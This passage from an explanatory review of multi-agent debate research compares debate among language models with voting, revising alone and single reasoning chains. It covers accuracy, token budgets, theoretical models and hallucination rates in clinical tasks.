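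On average, the final answer from Liang's method was less accurate than the first debater's opening answer. Smit and colleagues added an instruction to agree with the other debater a given percentage of the time. Changing that percentage improved the method by about 15% on 376 medical exam questions. Setting it to 90% moved the method from worst to best on MedQA.

The 90% setting does not work well for every task or model. On counterintuitive arithmetic problems, similar to those Liang's team designed the method for, more agreement made the results worse. The setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model. Smit and colleagues also chose it using MedQA questions, so its lead might be smaller on new ones. When they chose each method's settings using other datasets, self-consistency and Medprompt did best on the medical questions. Debate may therefore be worth tuning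 for a large, stable set of similar questions, but without tuning it is unlikely to be a good choice for an unfamiliar task.

### Why an exchange may leave accuracy unchanged

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) attributes part of the problem to tests in which all debaters are copies of one model, and recommends mixing models. Studies have found that mixed teams correct wrong majorities more often, but that their debates do not clearly outperform a vote among those same models.

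Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven datasets. The researchers took a vote on the first answers, let the copies debate, then took another vote and compared the average accuracies.

| Model | One answer | Vote on first answers | After two exchanges | After five exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
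| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The shorter debate lost to the first vote even though it used fifteen answers and the vote used five. For Qwen, the gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the shorter debate 76%. Without arithmetic, the two are nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. With Llama, the vote won on five of the seven datasets.

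Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief, in which a debater keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. Take a question with two possible answers and five identical debaters:

1. Each debater starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with a probability of 3/5, or 60%.
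2. The five answer independently. On average, three of their answers are right.
3. Each debater reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one to the count for each. If k answers were right, its new probability of answering correctly is (3 + k)/10.
4. Since k is 3 on average, the new probability is 6/10 on average, which is still 60%.
5. The same calculation applies to every later exchange.

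More generally, suppose a debater's counts add up to A and its probability of a right answer is p. If it reads n answers from debaters whose average probability is p̄, its expected probability afterwards is

(A·p + n·p̄) / (A + n)

This equals p whenever p̄ equals p, as it does for identical copies that all read one another. In that case p is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its current value. Individual debates still move towards the right or the wrong answer, but the gains and losses cancel on average.

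The accuracy of the vote changes during debate because the debaters stop being independent. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, all five debaters share the same updated belief, and a vote on their new answers is right 66.7% of the time. If they continued until they always agreed, the vote would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single debater. Qwen's arithmetic results fit this pattern at first. It scored 81.4% alone, 99% by vote and 76% after two exchanges. But accuracy then fell to 67%, well below the score for a single answer, so the exchange also did harm that the theoretical model does not explain.

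For a debate to be useful, right answers must influence debaters more than wrong ones do. Suppose three of the five answers are right and each right answer adds two to the count instead of one. A debater's probability of a right answer then rises from 60% to (3 + 6)/(5 + 6 + 2) = 69%. A derivation that readers can check, a calculator's output or a reliable document could give right answers this extra weight. Mixing strong and weak debaters is not enough, because the weak ones may improve while the strong ones get worse. Choi and colleagues prove that a measure of the whole group's belief stays constant on average even when the debaters differ.

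Real debaters sometimes respond more to right answers than the equal-pull model predicts. They did in Ferreira's and Hao's experiments, but the advantage was too small for debate to beat voting or reconsidering alone.

Choi and colleagues also tried to build in such an advantage. When software used the answer key to stop debaters from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average accuracy after five exchanges reached 82.9%. Users don't have that key, so the researchers substituted the majority's answer. In one version, a debater keeps any answer that matches the majority. In another, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but their best average was about 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting on the first answers.

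### Reconsidering alone

Comparing debate with a vote on first answers doesn't show whether the debaters would have improved simply by having a second chance. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with ten copies of a small model. Each copy answered a question and revised its answer twice, and then a vote decided the final answer. When revising, the copies saw either their peers' answers and reasoning, reasoning about unrelated problems, or only their own previous answer. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult subjects from MMLU.

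| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone | Tokens, debate | Tokens, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
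| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Revising alone was more accurate than debate in all six cases and used between 29% and 45% as many tokens, though the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Giving a model reasoning about unrelated problems also produced better results than giving it its peers' reasoning in five of the six cases. Some of the unrelated reasoning may have supplied a useful arithmetic method or format, but it could not have corrected a particular mistake.

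Qwen scored 25.6% on GSM-Hard with one answer, and debate more than doubled its accuracy. Someone who compared debate with those first answers, without the other two conditions, would have reached a different conclusion and credited the exchange with the gain.

The set-up may have disadvantaged debate. The software cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which could remove the step that exposed an error, and it listed the most confident peers first. When each Qwen debater saw two peers instead of nine, debate still did no better than revising alone. Five of the six rows use only 100 questions each. The results are strong evidence against this kind of debate among small models, but weaker evidence about debaters that can read complete arguments.

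### When reading leaves too little room to think

A debater that reads its peers may have less room for its own reasoning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, turn this into a theory for cases where reading and writing share one limited context window. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, each peer's message takes m and fixed instructions take c, a debater in a group of n has

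g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

tokens left for reasoning. An independent sample has W − q − c.

More room raises accuracy up to a ceiling. Nguyen, Gupta and Le measured single models with different limits on their output and found an S-shaped curve. Accuracy is near zero when the limit is too short for a solution, rises steeply, then levels off. They write the share of the ceiling that a model reaches as

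φ(g) = g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

where g₀ is the number of tokens at which the model reaches half its ceiling and κ sets how steep the rise is. If p_max is the ceiling without peers, debate can beat voting over the same number of answers only if reading peers raises that ceiling by an amount Δ that satisfies

Δ · φ(debater's room) > p_max · (φ(sample's room) − φ(debater's room))

The left side is the benefit of better information, and the right side is the accuracy lost to having less room. Suppose the ceiling is 80%, g₀ is 400 and κ is 2. The question takes 200 tokens, each peer message 300 and the instructions none. For a debate among five:

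| Window | Room in a sample | Room in a debate | Rise in the ceiling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1,800 | 600 | More than 30 points |
| 8,000 tokens | 7,800 | 6,600 | Less than 0.1 point |

Debate cannot win in the small window, because the ceiling would have to exceed 100%, but in the large window almost any useful information from a peer would be enough for it to win.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le compared debate with voting using five open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on four tests, for a total of 980 combinations of model, test, window and group size. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them. In a paired statistical test, voting was significantly better in 57% of the combinations and debate in 0.5%, while the rest showed no clear difference. Voting led by 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens but by less than one point at 6,000. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, there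 was still no clear difference at 32,000 tokens.

The 93% does not estimate how often voting would win in practice, because many of the 980 combinations use windows far smaller than those of current models, and the same models and questions recur throughout. If every debater had a separate allowance for reading, the theory would no longer predict that larger groups collapse. The near-tie in large windows is more relevant to current models, since reading takes up little of the room for reasoning there and debate still gained no clear advantage. When the researchers directly measured whether reading a peer's response raised a model's ceiling, the effects were small and went in both directions.

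The theory is also useful for choosing the number of debaters, because it predicts the best number from tests of one model working alone. Debates with the predicted number were on average 1.4 points less accurate than debates with the best number found by trying them all.

### Conditions in which debate comes out ahead

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found a small lead for debate. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and matched methods by estimated running time, up to about 20 times that of a single step-by-step answer. The table shows each method's best result.

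| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 64.3% |
| Vote over ten samples | 68.7% |
| Debate, four debaters and two rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-Agents, five instances and four layers | 71.4% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so debate's 1.3-point lead could be due to chance. A paired test might give a clearer answer, since all the methods were tested on the same questions. Picking the best result for each method also slightly favoured debate and Mixture-of-Agents, because they had two settings to vary, such as the numbers of debaters and rounds, while the vote had only the number of samples.

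How the budget was counted probably also helped debate. A model processes a prompt all at once but writes one token at a time, so reading adds less to the running time than writing does. Nguyen, Gupta and Le attribute the conflict with their own results to a related difference, which is that Wunderlich's debaters did not have to fit their reading and reasoning into one shared window. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware may therefore get better value from debate than someone who pays for every token.

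Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency when the computation budget covers no more than three single answers. With larger budgets, adding debaters helped up to a total of four, and the best debates never needed more than two rounds. Extra computation helped most on questions that the model rarely solved alone, where the largest budgets raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points across all methods, compared with 2.2 points on easy questions. Model size mattered more than the method or the amount of computation. No method raised the 8-billion-weight Llama's accuracy above 53%, even when it used more computation than the 70-billion-weight version needed for one answer.

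In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared debate with a single long chain of reasoning, rather than with a vote, on questions that required combining several facts. Both methods had the same limit on reasoning tokens. The averages cover four models and two datasets.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | One chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|
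| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate's lead at 100 tokens is not a promising sign, because the models produced no useful reasoning at that limit. Final answers also did not count toward the limit, so the debaters may have done some of their work in those answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is another exception. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and a single chain scored 41.9%. But Gemini often stopped reasoning well before the limit when it worked alone. Prompting it to first consider different readings of the question raised the single chain's score to 45.5%, so much of debate's lead came from using more of the available token budget.

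Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect one chain to win. Let C be everything a single model has in front of it, M the messages that several instances write from C, and Y the right answer. Information theory guarantees that

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but cannot create any. The guarantee is about an ideal reader, though, and real models overlook things in long or confusing text. It also doesn't cover teams in which different models or separate searches bring in information that the single model lacks.

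To test the first exception, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, a team that split the question into steps did better than the single chain. The single chain did better when they replaced only 30%, or when they only added irrelevant sentences. The team passed partial results from one member to the next instead of debating, so the experiment suggests where debate might help but doesn't show that it does.

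### Measuring hallucination in the reasoning

Most of these studies count right answers, but a reader may also act on the explanation. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, checked the claims inside the explanations. They compared a single model with three kinds of team, each made up of copies of one model:

- In the panel, three specialists answer separately, and a moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
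- In the debate, three debaters exchange answers over two rounds, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.
- In the hierarchy, three instances propose answers, three more answer again after reading the proposals, and a synthesizer combines the results.

The models were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B, all with reasoning modes switched off. Each system handled 200 cases from each of three tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and flagging unsupported statements in a summary of a hospital stay, with a reason for each.

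Another model, Gemma 4 31B, split every explanation into single claims and checked them. For the exam questions, it compared each claim with a human-written explanation and, if that didn't cover the claim, with passages from medical textbooks and reference articles. A claim counted as a contradiction if a reference refuted it, and as a fabrication if no reference confirmed or refuted it. In the other two tasks, Gemma checked for claims that contradicted the patient's records or each other. The hallucination rate is the share of each explanation's claims that had one of these faults, averaged across explanations.

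Teams scored higher than the single model on the task itself in 23 of 36 comparisons (four models, three teams and three tasks). In 24 of the 36, the change in hallucination was too small to distinguish from zero. Hallucination decreased in four of the other 12, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and increased in eight, spread over the other three models. About two such changes would be likely by chance, so chance cannot explain most of the 12. The table gives the hallucination rates of the strongest and weakest cases on two tasks.

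| System | GPT-5.4-mini, exam | Llama-3.2-3B, exam | GPT-5.4-mini, patient notes | Llama-3.2-3B, patient notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 15.3% | 29.7% | 2.8% | 14.2% |
| Panel | 13.1% | 32.6% | 2.2% | 13.9% |
| Debate | 14.3% | 35.1% | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Hierarchy | 13.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% | 14.6% |

The choice of model made a much larger difference than the choice of team. Models with better task scores also hallucinated less, but this relationship did not appear when only the team around a model changed. Different kinds of hallucination could also move in opposite directions. In DeepSeek's panel, contradictions on the exam questions fell from 5.6% to 4.9% of claims, while fabrications rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. Counting only claims that a reference could refute would have shown an improvement.

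Larger teams did not help, as going from three to seven instances measurably changed the hallucination rate in only one of 12 comparisons. Replacing the synthesizer with GPT-5.4-mini, which then combined the answers of Llama instances, reduced contradictions on the exam from 14.8% to 4.4% of claims. But GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the Llama team did not make its answers more factual.

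Jang and colleagues suspected that a team's effect depends on how well its model revises text. They showed each model the hallucinated claims in its own explanations and asked for a rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini cut contradictions by 53%, fabrications by 33% and conflicts with the patient's records by 22%. DeepSeek reduced all three by 16% to 31%, and Qwen reduced only contradictions, by 19%. Llama did not measurably reduce any of them and introduced new contradictions between its own claims about twice as often as the other models.

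The model that gained most from correction was therefore the one whose teams hallucinated less, and the model that gained nothing had the largest increases in hallucination. A quick rewriting test is therefore a sensible check before building a team. But results from only four models do not prove that revision is the cause, and DeepSeek used its corrections well even though its panel fabricated more. The rewriting test is also easier than a debate, because the researchers pointed out errors that debaters would have to find themselves and, for the exam questions, supplied the reference text.

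Several features of the scoring make the rates less reliable. Gemma agreed with two of the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other, but less well on contradictions within an explanation. True claims missing from the references count as fabrications, so the measured fabrication rate is an upper limit. A system can also lower this rate by adding true but unimportant statements, because the rate is a share of all claims. For example, three false claims make up 15% of 20 claims but 10% of 30. Testers should therefore report the number of false claims as well as their share.

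The results may not extend to models that reason at length, search for evidence or work in mixed teams. The comparison was also uneven, since the single model wrote one explanation and every team wrote at least four. This makes the eight increases stronger evidence against using teams, but GPT-5.4-mini's decreases could have come from either the exchange or the extra drafts. The panel's specialists never read one another's answers, yet GPT-5.4-mini's hallucination rate was slightly lower in the panel than in the debate on both tasks in the table, so there is no sign that the exchange itself removed the errors.
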